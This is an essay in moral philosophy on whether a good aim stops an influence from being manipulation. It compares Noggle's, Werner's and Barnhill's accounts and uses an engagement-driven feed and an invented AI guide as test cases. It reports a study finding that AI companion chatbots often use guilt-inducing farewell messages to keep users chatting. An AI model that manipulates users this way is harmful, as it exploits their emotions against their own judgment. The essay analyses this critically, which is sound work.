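# Does a Benevolent Aim Stop an Influence from Being Manipulation?

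## The question, and two cases that share one technique

Moral philosophers use "manipulation" to mean influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and calling something manipulation is usually a criticism. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them, while coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, as when a robber makes her choose between her money and her life. Much everyday influence falls between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya once he has run out of reasons. These include making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his.

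Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent, a work of medical ethics, contains one of the earliest sustained treatments of the subject. They imagine a physician whose patient needs a drug. She could convince him to take it, force him to, or let him see that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he gives in to stay on good terms with her. In the last case he could still refuse, but it would be awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this middle course between persuasion and force as manipulation, even though the physician may want only her patient's recovery.

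The middle ground between persuasion and coercion also holds influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression, though his clothes give the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on other days. So manipulation must involve something more than falling between the two. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the search for this further condition the demarcation problem. They consider it difficult partly because a manipulated person still does something voluntarily, so a theory can't define manipulation simply as taking away someone's choice.

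The identification question is which influences are manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. The two are easy to confuse, and a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference. Tonya has decided, freely and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner, but she is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from doing so. Plausibly, he does nothing wrong on balance, but his act is plausibly still a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent in a way that stronger considerations can outweigh, because it would have been better to help her by some other means. On that reading, his good aim justifies the manipulation but doesn't stop it from being manipulation. Someone who thinks that good aims bear on identification would instead say that Irving never manipulated her, so there is nothing to justify.

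What counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong are different questions, though an answer to one limits the answers to the other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn a job candidate for dressing well. Whether a benevolent aim stops an influence from being manipulation is a question about what counts as manipulation.

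"Aim" is also ambiguous. It can mean the motive, which is why the influencer cares at all; the goal, which is what the person is supposed to do or become; or the plan for the means, which is the state of mind the influencer intends to produce along the way. Suppose two physicians both want their patient to get well (motive) and to take the drug (goal). One plans for him to understand what the drug does, and the other plans for him to dread her displeasure. They are equally benevolent, because benevolence depends on motive and goal, but their plans for the means differ completely.

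Most definitions that mention intention concern the third layer. Robert Noggle's, for instance, requires an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general requirement, that the manipulator be an agent who acts intentionally, from a specific one, that her intentions have a particular content. Both physicians meet the general requirement, so only the content of their plans could distinguish them.

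The outer layers can also be bad when the plan for the means looks good. Moti Gorin, whose example Jongepier and Klenk discuss, imagines a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She cares nothing about the cause, but has found that such arguments win their votes. Her plan for the means looks impeccable, since she intends the voters to accept sound arguments. The fault is in her motive, and Gorin thinks she still manipulates them. So a few philosophers do think the outer layers matter, at least when those layers are bad.

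### How an engagement recommender chooses

Much of the recent interest in manipulation comes from worries about software, and above all about engagement recommenders: systems that pick what to show by predicting what will keep the user watching, clicking or returning. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on the experience of people who work on large commercial systems, sets out the design that most of these systems share. For each candidate item, the system estimates the probability that this user will respond in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

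score = w₁ × P(response 1) + w₂ × P(response 2) + …

The score may also include other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Many systems then compare the remaining items with one another and re-rank them, so that the top of the list isn't ten videos on one topic. The code that X has published for its feed works in roughly this way. According to a January 2026 article in the trade outlet PPC Land, it predicts 15 kinds of response to a post. These include liking, replying, sharing and lingering, as well as blocking, muting and reporting, which count against the post.

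Suppose, using made-up numbers, that finishing a video has a weight of 1, sharing it 5 and blocking its author −20. For one video the system predicts these responses with probabilities of 50%, 2% and 0.1%, which gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.58. For another it predicts 40%, 6% and 0.4%, which gives 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.62. The second video ranks higher, although fewer people would finish it and four times as many would block its author. The predictions also don't capture why anyone responds. A video that a user finishes because it teaches her something adds the same amount to the score as one she finishes because she can't stop watching.

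Apps can choose the wording of their messages in a similar way, using a bandit algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, records the results, and shifts towards the options that have worked best while still occasionally trying the others. Duolingo, the language-learning company, described its version in a blog post from about 2020. Its engineers analysed about 200 million practice reminders from a 34-day period and scored each template by how many learners completed a lesson after receiving it, comparing it only with other templates sent to the same type of learner. Duolingo also cheerfully concedes in the post that most people have swiped away one of these reminders and "probably felt a bit guilty" about it.

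### The feed case and the guide case

The two cases below are invented. A user is about to close an app at night when a message appears: "Leaving already? The others who started tonight are still here." The statement is true, and it works by making her feel mildly guilty about leaving. The app shows this message because it kept more users from leaving than any other message the system tried at this point.

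In the feed case, the app is a video feed, and staying means watching more videos. In the guide case, the app is an AI guide, and staying means finishing an exercise she signed up for to curb her compulsive shopping.

| Layer of aim | Feed case | Guide case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Income from her attention | Concern for her welfare |
| Goal | She watches more videos | She finishes the exercise and gets her shopping under control |
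| Plan for the means | She feels mildly guilty about leaving | She feels mildly guilty about leaving |

The bottom row relies on an assumption, since software found the sentence by trial and error and perhaps nobody planned the guilt. Accounts based on intention need an intention to assess, so suppose that a designer at each company has seen the test results, understands how the sentence gets its effect, and keeps it for that reason.

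Real apps use tactics similar to the one in the feed case. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to the chatbot characters on each of six popular apps and sorted the replies. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used a tactic such as implying that the chatbot would suffer or hinting at something the user would miss. The most common tactic, making the user feel that she was leaving too soon, closely resembles the invented message. In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 American adults, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary goodbye, compared with 43 seconds after "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!"

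These figures don't settle what manipulation is, because the researchers had classed the tactics as manipulative before they measured anything. They do raise a doubt about the mechanism invented for the two cases, because guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages, and over half of the people who replied to the "leaving already" line did so politely. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to have little effect in a single short chat with a stranger, and a user who has spent weeks with a guide might respond differently. Still, the two cases simply assume mild guilt, and that assumption should not be read as a finding about messages of this kind.

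The guide case also resembles real systems. The sixth app in the audit, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative farewells. This suggests that a guide doesn't need such lines, but one app is weak evidence about guides in general. Other health programmes do choose their prompts by results. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes one such text-message programme with 1,100 users. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer and Islambouli, 2026) compared five ways of producing daily messages to encourage exercise, some with a bandit and some with a language model, among 54 people over four weeks. People found the messages no more helpful when a bandit picked the behaviour-change technique than when everything was left to the language model.

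The closest parallel is a trial called LowSalt4Life 2, which *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes from the designers' side. The participants have high blood pressure and need to eat less salt. When one of them arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, an algorithm decides whether to send a reminder. The trial team wants people to choose low-salt food, but a phone can't detect that, so the team trains the algorithm on engagement, rewarding it when the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proxy and that it may fail late in the trial, when a participant who has learned to choose well no longer needs the app and stops opening it.

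The invented guide has the same weakness. The company chose the sentence that "kept the most users from leaving," but users staying indicates less compulsive shopping only as long as the exercise helps. Both companies chose their sentence by how many users stayed, though their motives and goals differ.

### Three senses of "identical technique"

It would be natural to say that the feed and the guide use an identical technique for different ends. That could mean three things.

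The two cases share the same words, but this is a weak sense of "the same technique" because the same words can influence people in different ways. If the exercise were a live group session, a user who had assumed that everyone was gone might learn otherwise from "the others are still here". The sentence would then influence her by giving her a fact to reason with, not by making her feel guilty.

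It could mean the same psychological mechanism, which the cases also share by stipulation. In both, the user stays because she feels mildly guilty about leaving.

Or it could mean the same relation to the person's reasons, and in that sense the two cases may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if what Tonya means to do is seriously immoral, perhaps it is not manipulative of Irving to make her feel guilty about preferring it. Her guilt would fit what she means to do. Nobody has an obligation to keep watching a video feed, so guilt about closing one has no basis. But the user of the guide committed to the exercise for a purpose of her own, so a little guilt about dropping it halfway may be reasonable.

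The guilt in the guide's sentence fits her situation only loosely. The sentence mentions the other users, who are not why she signed up, and because it is late, she may have a better reason to sleep than to finish. The difference between the guide and the feed disappears if we compare why each app chose the sentence. Jongepier and Klenk describe a view that asks whether an influencer chose a method because it would reveal reasons to the person or because it would get her to act. Both apps chose the sentence because it got people to stay. Whether the guide's technique is "identical" to the feed's therefore depends on whether one looks at how well the guilt fits her situation or at why the apps chose the sentence.

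Philosophers have sorted definitions of manipulation in several ways. For a question about aims, it is useful to sort them by what makes an influence manipulative, though some theories could fit more than one category. On an intention-based account, it is what the influencer is trying to do to the person's mind. On a process-based account, it is how the influence works, for example by staying hidden or bypassing her reasoning. On an effect-based account, it is the result for her thinking or her interests.

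## Accounts based on what the influencer intends

The best-known intention-based account, set out in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), begins with eight examples. A swindler poses as a police officer, and a charity keeps quiet about its overheads. An advertisement links a car with youth and sex appeal without telling an outright lie. A man sulks until his friend gives in. B. F. Skinner's students, as the story goes, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and so conditioned him to lecture from the hallway. In two examples from *Othello*, Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence of his wife's infidelity and plays on his jealousy. In the last, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. Only some of these influences involve deception, so deception can't be what unites them. Noggle argues that in every case someone tries to lead another person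 astray.

### Ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator adjusts. Each kind of lever has proper settings, which he calls norms or ideals. People already try to keep to these settings, and a manipulator pushes the levers away from them.

Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Lying breaks the rule that beliefs should be true. The rule about attention covers subtler methods, such as pointing to true but irrelevant facts, hiding a relevant fact among many others, or leaving it out, as the charity does.

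A person's desires should match what she herself believes she has most reason to do. Conditioning can break this match by making a professor want to move towards the door without convincing him that he has any reason to. Temptation breaks it too, as when Satan tries to make Christ want bread more than he wants to fast, although Christ believes that he should go on fasting.

Emotions should rest on true beliefs and be of the right kind. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, it is appropriate for Peter to feel some sadness. When Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry about it, he is trying to produce the wrong emotion. Emotions also direct attention, and they should make a fact stand out only as much as it matters to the decision at hand. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he would like,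 so the sulking gives her no information. He wants her sympathy to give his preference more weight than it deserves that evening. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about lay-offs at work. Jack reminds her of them while they discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her worry may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to that decision.

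A mental state misses its ideal when it is a false belief, misdirected attention, a desire at odds with what the person thinks she has reason to do, or an unfitting emotion. Hardly anyone's mental states are ideal, so Noggle specifies that the manipulator tries to make them worse than they already are.

### Whose ideals count

Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to it. So whose standard should settle whether a state is faulty? It could be an objective one, if there is one, or the standard that the influenced person holds for herself, or the standard that the influencer holds for her. Noggle chooses the influencer's, which gives the following definition:

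A acts manipulatively towards B if and only if A tries to make B's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of what A considers ideal for B.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, compares the influenced person's state with what it would otherwise have been. On that wording, someone who keeps another person from correcting a mistake may also manipulate her, even though he only keeps her state from changing.

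Noggle first argues for the influencer's standpoint by comparing manipulation with lying. Suppose a man tells the police that a fugitive is in the cellar, believing that she is in the attic. He has lied, even if she has since moved to the cellar. Noggle regards lying as one form of manipulation, so he thinks it would be odd to judge the liar by his own beliefs and the manipulator by the facts. On an objective standard, a person who passes on what she believes is true and relevant might count as having manipulated someone, while a liar who happened to be right might not. Noggle then extends the influencer's standard from beliefs to desires and emotions by symmetry.

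That extension is the weak point of the argument. A speaker only has to compare what he says with what he believes to find out whether he is lying. As Werner points out, a manipulator's ideals concern how someone else should think, want and feel, which are much less straightforward to consult. Werner adds that some philosophers require a lie to be false, so the parallel with lying could also support a partly objective definition of manipulation.

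The second argument is that people must be able to tell whether they are manipulating. An influencer often doesn't know what ideals another person holds for himself, let alone which ideals are correct, but she can know what she herself thinks. If manipulation depended on anything else, people would often manipulate without knowing it, and Noggle sees little sense in prohibiting something that people can't tell they are doing.

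On Noggle's account, outsiders can hardly tell whether someone has been manipulated. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, an observer must know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle accepts this, and concludes that a norm against manipulation should work more through people's guilt about their own conduct than through blame for other people's. That advice is better suited to friends and couples than to a company whose users will never meet the designer.

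### The same activity in two directions

The definition doesn't mention any method of influence, so Noggle concludes that the same activity can be brainwashing or behaviour therapy, depending on which way the influencer means to move the person. A psychologist is giving therapy when they condition a patient to desire what the patient believes she has reason to do. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, is engaged in moral persuasion. Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling", which works by means other than offering reasons but is intended to bring the person closer to the ideal.

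He argues that no list of inherently manipulative techniques could draw this distinction, because the techniques on it would all have innocent uses. He also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden from its target. A person may know that someone is tempting her or playing on her feelings, and the attempt may still succeed.

This is the strongest case that two people can use the same technique while only one of them manipulates. If the direction the influencer intends is what separates brainwashing from therapy, then using guilt isn't manipulative in itself. The feed and the guide could differ even though they have the same message and mechanism.

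The verdict, however, applies to what the influencer does, since Noggle treats acting manipulatively as more basic than being manipulated. Two designers of the guide might both plan for the user to feel the same mild guilt about leaving the other participants. The first thinks she owes them nothing. The second used to run support groups and believes that people who start a session together owe one another their company until the end. On Noggle's definition, the first designer manipulates the user and the second counsels her, although her experience is the same. Anyone who thinks of manipulation mainly as something that happens to a user will find this hard to accept.

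### A good goal and a fitting state

Noggle's definition concerns whether the influencer aims to move a person towards or away from fitting beliefs, desires and emotions, which is different from aiming to help or harm them. The designers in the feed case and the guide case both know that guilt keeps users from leaving, but the descriptions so far leave open whether they think the guilt is warranted. Applying Noggle's definition requires knowing this, so the table adds it and varies the designers' goal separately.

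| | Designer thinks the intended state is fitting | Designer thinks the intended state is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: the user's welfare** | The guide makes her regret dropping her own plan: not manipulation | The guide makes her feel guilty towards strangers to whom she owes nothing: manipulation |
| **Goal: the company's income** | The feed makes her look forward to a concert that she asked to hear about: not manipulation | The feed makes her feel guilty towards the same strangers: manipulation |

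On these accounts, whether the designer is manipulating people depends on whether he intends to put them in a faulty mental state. It makes no difference whether his goal is good or selfish.

Regret belongs on the left because the user signed up to curb her shopping, and stopping halfway sets that plan back. The regret rests on a true belief and bears on her decision, but it could still be excessive. A designer who wants it to be strong enough to make her ignore that it is midnight, despite thinking the hour matters, is doing what Hansel does when he sulks.

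In a footnote, Noggle describes someone who puts another person into a less than ideal state in order to move her from there to an ideal one. He calls this benevolent or paternalistic manipulation. The guide's designer does this if he uses unwarranted guilt to make the user want what she herself thinks she has most reason to do. Noggle thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong because it is an attempt to thwart a person's own aims as a rational and moral agent, and so degrades her. Whether benevolent manipulation is permissible depends partly on how important the final state is, whether she could reach it in some other way, and how far the intermediate state falls short of the ideal.

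The guide does rather badly by those tests. The guilt is mild and her goal is quite valuable, but the designer could have used an honest prompt that reminded her of her own plan, so he can't easily claim that he needed to use guilt.

Moti Gorin's politician uses sound arguments only to win votes. Her goal is selfish, but the state she tries to produce in her audience is fitting, so on Noggle's definition she doesn't manipulate anyone. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* defends Noggle's theory against a challenge from Gorin, but adds that manipulation essentially involves deceiving people about one's intentions. With that addition, fewer influences would count as manipulation. For example, a guide that openly told the user it was trying to make her feel guilty would not be manipulating her, even if she had no reason to feel guilty.

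### The sincere designer, the advertiser and the racist

Suppose the feed's designer sincerely believes more viewing is good for people because it relaxes them and keeps them company. This belief concerns only his goal, so it isn't enough to clear him of manipulation. He must also believe that a user who closes the app at night has something to feel guilty about, and few designers are likely to believe that.

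The ideal for desires also counts against him. If he knows that the user thinks she ought to go to bed, then by making her want to stay he is trying to set her desire against her own judgment, as Satan does with the bread. Even if he sincerely thinks her judgment is mistaken, he should be trying to change her mind. He could avoid this charge only by holding a different ideal for desires, for instance that they should follow what is really good for her, whatever she believes. Noggle leaves it unclear whether an influencer may choose his own ideals when they are this basic.

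Noggle accepts that influencers do not manipulate when they sincerely believe their targets ought to be in the state they are trying to produce. Gillian Brock suggested to him that a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion is a counterexample. Noggle replied that such an advertiser is not manipulating, just as an eccentric who believes and preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, though he wondered whether sincere advertisers exist. He also thinks that a racist who tries to stir up racial fears that he believes his listeners ought to have is not manipulating them. But the racist may be behaving worse than a cynic who only pretends to be racist, because he really holds the pernicious beliefs. In Noggle's view, children who sulk because they sincerely think their troubles matter more than other people's are selfish but not manipulative.

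This position is consistent, and Noggle is right that people can do wrong in many ways without manipulating anyone. But the position has an awkward result for the feed. If a company's staff gradually talked themselves into believing that users really ought to feel a pang when they leave, the company would, by Noggle's definition, stop manipulating people even though its message stayed the same.

### Werner's principal and Egon

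Werner gives harder cases involving a sincere racist. A school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from a long-oppressed group. He wants her to fear his group's power, and he thinks this fear is ideal for her because it reminds her of her place. In another version, he also wants to keep her from thinking clearly, because he thinks it fitting for her simply to obey. By his own standards he is moving her towards her ideal condition, so he apparently isn't manipulating her.

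Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires. He is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him, so he lies to people and plays on their feelings. He can never lead anyone astray by his own standards. Werner regards Egon as an extreme case of an ordinary bias. The more self-interest distorts someone's idea of what is good for others, the less often he will count as a manipulator by that measure, though one would expect the opposite.

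Werner also finds that the definition wrongly counts some influence as manipulation. One day the principal is helpful and informative out of professional habit, though he still believes that the student would be better off uneducated. This moves her away from what he considers her ideal, so the definition seems to imply that he manipulates her by treating her well.

Werner traces the problem to a conflict between two requirements. The endorsement requirement is that the influencer follow her own ideals. The identification requirement is that she judge what is ideal for the recipient, which means making some effort to take the recipient's position. If she only imagines herself in the recipient's place, she ignores the differences between them, but if she adopts all of the recipient's values, she is no longer using her own ideals.

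Werner argues that Noggle's account needs the identification requirement but can't supply it. To tell whether the principal's ideals are about the student's good, and not his own longing for power, one must ask whether they are a remotely plausible view of her good. But Noggle adopted the influencer's standpoint to avoid making such judgments. Werner compares the ideals to a biography of David Hume in which nothing matches Hume's life. The title alone doesn't make it a book about Hume.

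Noggle has a good reply to the Egon example. Werner distinguishes general norms, such as the norm that beliefs should be true, from their application to a particular person, and he thinks Noggle was probably worried about disputes over application. If the influencer's opinion counts only in applying the norms, Egon can't decide that a convenient falsehood is an ideal belief. He may welcome her believing it, but he knows it is false. Noggle's parallel with lying supports this reading, because he wants deceptive manipulation to coincide with lying, and Egon lies.

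Noggle can also answer the case of the principal's lapse into decency. His account depends on what an influencer is trying to do, and a man who teaches well out of habit isn't trying to lead his student astray, even if he believes he is. But if foreseeing a faulty state isn't enough for manipulation, the account doesn't count a designer as a manipulator when he tests fifty messages, keeps the most effective one and never considers how it works. He may not even have a view about what users ought to feel. Michael Klenk and Marcia Baron require less of the manipulator's mental state, so their accounts would more easily count the designer as a manipulator. Anne Barnhill and Jason Hanna bring in standards that don't depend on the influencer's opinion.

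The principal who wants the student to be afraid is a harder case. He accepts that fear should fit the facts, but he sincerely holds a vile view of what the facts are. Noggle can only repeat that racism is a different charge from manipulation, and possibly a more serious one, but many people will want to accuse the principal of both.

The identification requirement seems to allow a workable middle course. An influencer can treat the other person's circumstances and commitments as facts, and then use her own judgment about which feelings suit them. Someone who doesn't care for dogs can still see that grief is fitting for a neighbour whose dog has died. The guide's designer would ask what suits a tired person who has signed up for this programme. Two conscientious designers might still disagree about whether the person's plan or her tiredness should count for more, so Werner is right that the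 test is not fully determinate. Any theory that relies on fitting emotions would have the same problem.

In a 2018 paper that Werner discusses, Noggle suggested using the influencer's own standard to judge whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and an objective standard for policy questions. One such question is whether health professionals should use nudges, which are small changes in how they present a choice. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulation". The suggestion would also make a large difference to how we judge the feed. Whether companies may send such a message to millions of people looks like a policy question, and under an objective standard the designer's sincere belief that the guilt is warranted would not count in his defense.

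### The Mistake Account and Cohen's criticism

The 1996 account does not easily cover tactics such as nagging and peer pressure. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone may have no false beliefs or unfitting emotions, and may simply be worn out. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) offers a "Mistake Account" meant to cover nagging and emotional blackmail as well as flattery and gaslighting. Under this account, manipulation is influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

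Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains how the definition covers both trickery and pressure. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, while in pressure it is an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgment. The parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the nagging at once.

If the guide's user thinks she should sleep but stays to get rid of an unpleasant feeling of guilt, she acts against her own judgment. If she thinks she should finish the exercise and is merely tempted to stop, the guilt helps her follow her judgment. In the second case, the guide introduces a mistake only if the guilt doesn't fit her situation.

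Intention may matter less here than it did in the 1996 account. That account concerned attempts, so under it Satan acted manipulatively even though Christ did not give in. An influence that "operates by introducing a mistake" seems to require an actual mistake, and the phrase doesn't refer to what the influencer was trying to do. Taken at face value, it moves the theory towards process-based and effect-based accounts. The designer's sincerity would then no longer stop his influence from being manipulation, since users can make mistakes whatever he believes.

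Some evidence supports a more conservative reading. According to Werner, Noggle's 2020 version of the theory still described manipulation as an attempt to get people to make a mistake, and Noggle presented that version as an extension of his earlier account. Werner adds that the 2020 version does not seem to specify whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. If the influencer's standard does, the sincere designer still does not count as manipulating the user. Benevolence as such makes no difference on either reading, because a mistake induced for the user's own good is still a mistake. Noggle now holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral but that extreme situations can justify it, and an unfinished exercise is not that extreme.

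Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open. The case of Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient is one reason for doubt. He takes the drug to stay on good terms with his physician, and he may have sensibly judged that her goodwill is worth it. If so, he has followed his better judgment and made no mistake, yet the pressure looks just as manipulative. Noggle would have to find a mistake elsewhere in the patient's thinking or deny that the physician manipulated him.

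Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, maintains that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own proposal counts influences as manipulative to the degree that they resemble clear cases, without giving necessary and sufficient conditions. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites those cases. Intending to influence someone in this way is only one relevant feature, along with getting into her head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, and effects that she doesn't want. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, scheduled for September 2026, in which each responds to the other's view.

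The guide resembles the clear cases less than the feed does, because the user wants to get her shopping under control. But each designer has found a sentence that sets off a feeling and uses it to keep her there. Noggle asks which way an influencer means to move the levers, whereas for Cohen it already matters that someone is moving them. Cohen therefore counts as manipulation some influence that Noggle would probably call counselling, such as soothing a person's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly. Cohen sees nothing wrong with such influence.

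## Accounts based on the effect on the person influenced

An influence can make a person's life go better while making her think less well, or the reverse. Anne Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft from 2012, describes two cases that illustrate this. In Medicine, a stubborn patient won't take a heart drug that would greatly reduce his chances of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes the drug. He is better off, although her flirting gave him no reason to take it. In Guilt Talk, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends a weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return the money, until she feels guilty enough to do so. She ends up poorer, but she is probably thinking more clearly about what she did.

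Barnhill counts the nurse's flirting as manipulation but not the father's lecture. Judging only by the person's interests would reverse both verdicts, at least if giving back the money is a loss for Janice. An effect-based account therefore has to specify which effect matters. Barnhill's definition refers to both the person's interests and the quality of the person's thinking, while Jason Hanna's refers to the quality of the person's thinking.

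### How interests enter Barnhill's definition

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right, but he defined trying to manipulate someone, and she wants to define succeeding. On her usage, Satan only tried to manipulate Christ. She also narrows the definition to exclude drugging someone. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her more agreeable, her emotions and judgment would be far from ideal, but Barnhill wouldn't call it manipulation, because she thinks manipulation acts on a person's psychology more directly than a drug does. She excludes lying and plain intimidation too, and admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc.

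These changes preserve the core of Noggle's view. In Guilt Trip, the companion to Guilt Talk, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father objects to the cost, but he keeps telling her instead that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels because she feels guilty. Barnhill stipulates that he considers this guilt excessive but considers guilt about embezzlement, as in Guilt Talk, appropriate. That is why he manipulates Janice only in Guilt Trip. He may well be right that she ought to save her money, but he still manipulates her.

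Barnhill brings in the influenced person's interests because of a case called Bush (Reelection), which she stresses is fictional. The political adviser Karl Rove wants President George W. Bush to approve torture, illegal wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq. He tells Bush that decisions that look tough will make him popular and get him re-elected. Rove believes this, and Bush agrees because he wants to win. By standards that Rove himself accepts, a president who invades a country to keep his job cares far too much about himself. Rove has therefore made Bush fall short of an ideal, but to Barnhill this looks like persuasion by information and advice rather than manipulation.

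Barnhill describes the scene as the mirror image of Guilt Trip. Janice feels too much guilt and gives too little weight to her own interests, while Bush does the reverse. Barnhill considers but rejects a condition that someone is manipulated only if she "doesn't act in her best interests". The condition would fit the intuition that Rove doesn't manipulate Bush, because Rove gets him to act in his own best interests. But the patient in Medicine also acts in his best interests, and Barnhill is confident that the nurse manipulates him.

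Her next idea is to exempt any influence that works by increasing a person's self-interested motivation. This separates Rove from the nurse, whose flirting doesn't make the patient care more about his health. But suppose Rove knows that Bush, a Yale graduate, feels intense malice towards Princeton graduates, and motivates him by reminding him that his likely opponent went to Princeton. To Barnhill, the reminder seems manipulative if the malice is a hot emotion that Bush could lose control of, but not if it is a settled trait that he controls. She explains that controlled malice usually serves the person who has it, whereas uncontrolled malice tends to make him act rashly.

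One more twist completes the definition. Rove is now secretly working for the opponent, and he stirs up the controlled kind of malice because voters will notice it in a debate and turn against Bush. This seems manipulative even though controlled malice is usually useful. So Barnhill arrives at roughly the following:

A manipulates B if and only if A intentionally and directly influences B so that B falls short of A's ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is typically not in B's self-interest or is likely not to be in the present context.

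### What "typically" does

The word "typically" means that Barnhill assesses the kind of influence, not just its result on one occasion. Deciding a medical question on the basis of a nurse's charm is not usually a good way for patients to look after themselves. The nurse's influence is still of that kind even though it led this patient to the right drug.

The table shows how the two halves of the clause combine. It includes another of Barnhill's examples, in which a seller bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. She counts this as manipulation. A bakery that puts cookies in an open window is not manipulating its customers, since a good smell is an acceptable reason for buying cookies.

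| | Likely to serve the person in this context | Likely not to serve the person in this context |
|---|---|---|
| **Typically serves people's interests** | Rove appeals to Bush's wish to be re-elected: not manipulation | Rove, secretly working for the opponent, stirs up Bush's controlled malice: manipulation |
| **Typically doesn't serve people's interests** | The nurse flirts the patient into taking his medicine: manipulation | The seller bakes cookies for the open house: manipulation |

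Because "or" joins the two halves, a bad context can turn a normally useful kind of influence into manipulation. A kind that is normally bad for people is still manipulation in a good context, though a benevolent influencer might hope otherwise.

Barnhill's case against "best interests" is stronger than her case for the clause that replaces it, because that clause depends heavily on the verdict about Bush and his re-election, which has another possible explanation. Rove tells Bush something that he believes, that bears on what Bush wants, and that Bush can assess for himself. This may be why it looks like advice, and if so, the definition may not need to mention interests at all. The reminder about Princeton would be a better test, because the opponent's university is no reason to invade anyone, but Barnhill's own intuition about that case wavers.

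### The published version

Barnhill's published 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, keeps the draft's clause about self-interest but omits the word "intentionally". It also refers to "ideals" without saying whose, whereas the draft specified the manipulator's ideals.

Maria, a character from the published chapter whom Werner discusses, helps to explain why the manipulator's ideals are a poor standard. She is an extreme narcissist with no opinion about what is ideal for other people. If only her ideals counted, nobody could fall short of them, however she treated people. Barnhill doesn't simply replace the influencer's standard with an objective one, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

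Both omissions matter for the feed and the guide. Without the word "intentionally", a sentence that software found by trial and error could count as manipulating users, even if nobody at the company understood how the sentence worked. And if the ideals needn't be the influencer's, a sincere designer may still be manipulating users.

### The guide case under Barnhill's clause

The user's interests bear on whether the guide's message manipulates her only if the message makes her fall short of an ideal. If she feels only a fitting regret about dropping her own plan, the guide is like Janice's father in Guilt Talk, and it doesn't manipulate her even if staying is bad for her. If she instead feels guilty towards the other users, to whom she owes nothing, she does fall short of an ideal, and her interests may matter.

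Barnhill's discussion suggests that guilt of that sort is typically against a person's interest. Janice's unwarranted guilt makes her give up something she wants for the sake of other people's feelings, as unwarranted guilt often does. Barnhill also offers a plainer version of her definition, on which manipulating someone means making her succumb to a weakness, a trait that tends to make people fall short of ideals in ways that aren't good for them. Her examples of weaknesses that guilt trips exploit include low self-esteem, a tendency to feel too much guilt, and "just tender-heartedness". A user who finds it hard to leave a group of strangers at midnight may have any of these. But Barnhill gives no data on how such guilt usually turns out, and a little of it probably keeps some people in useful habits.

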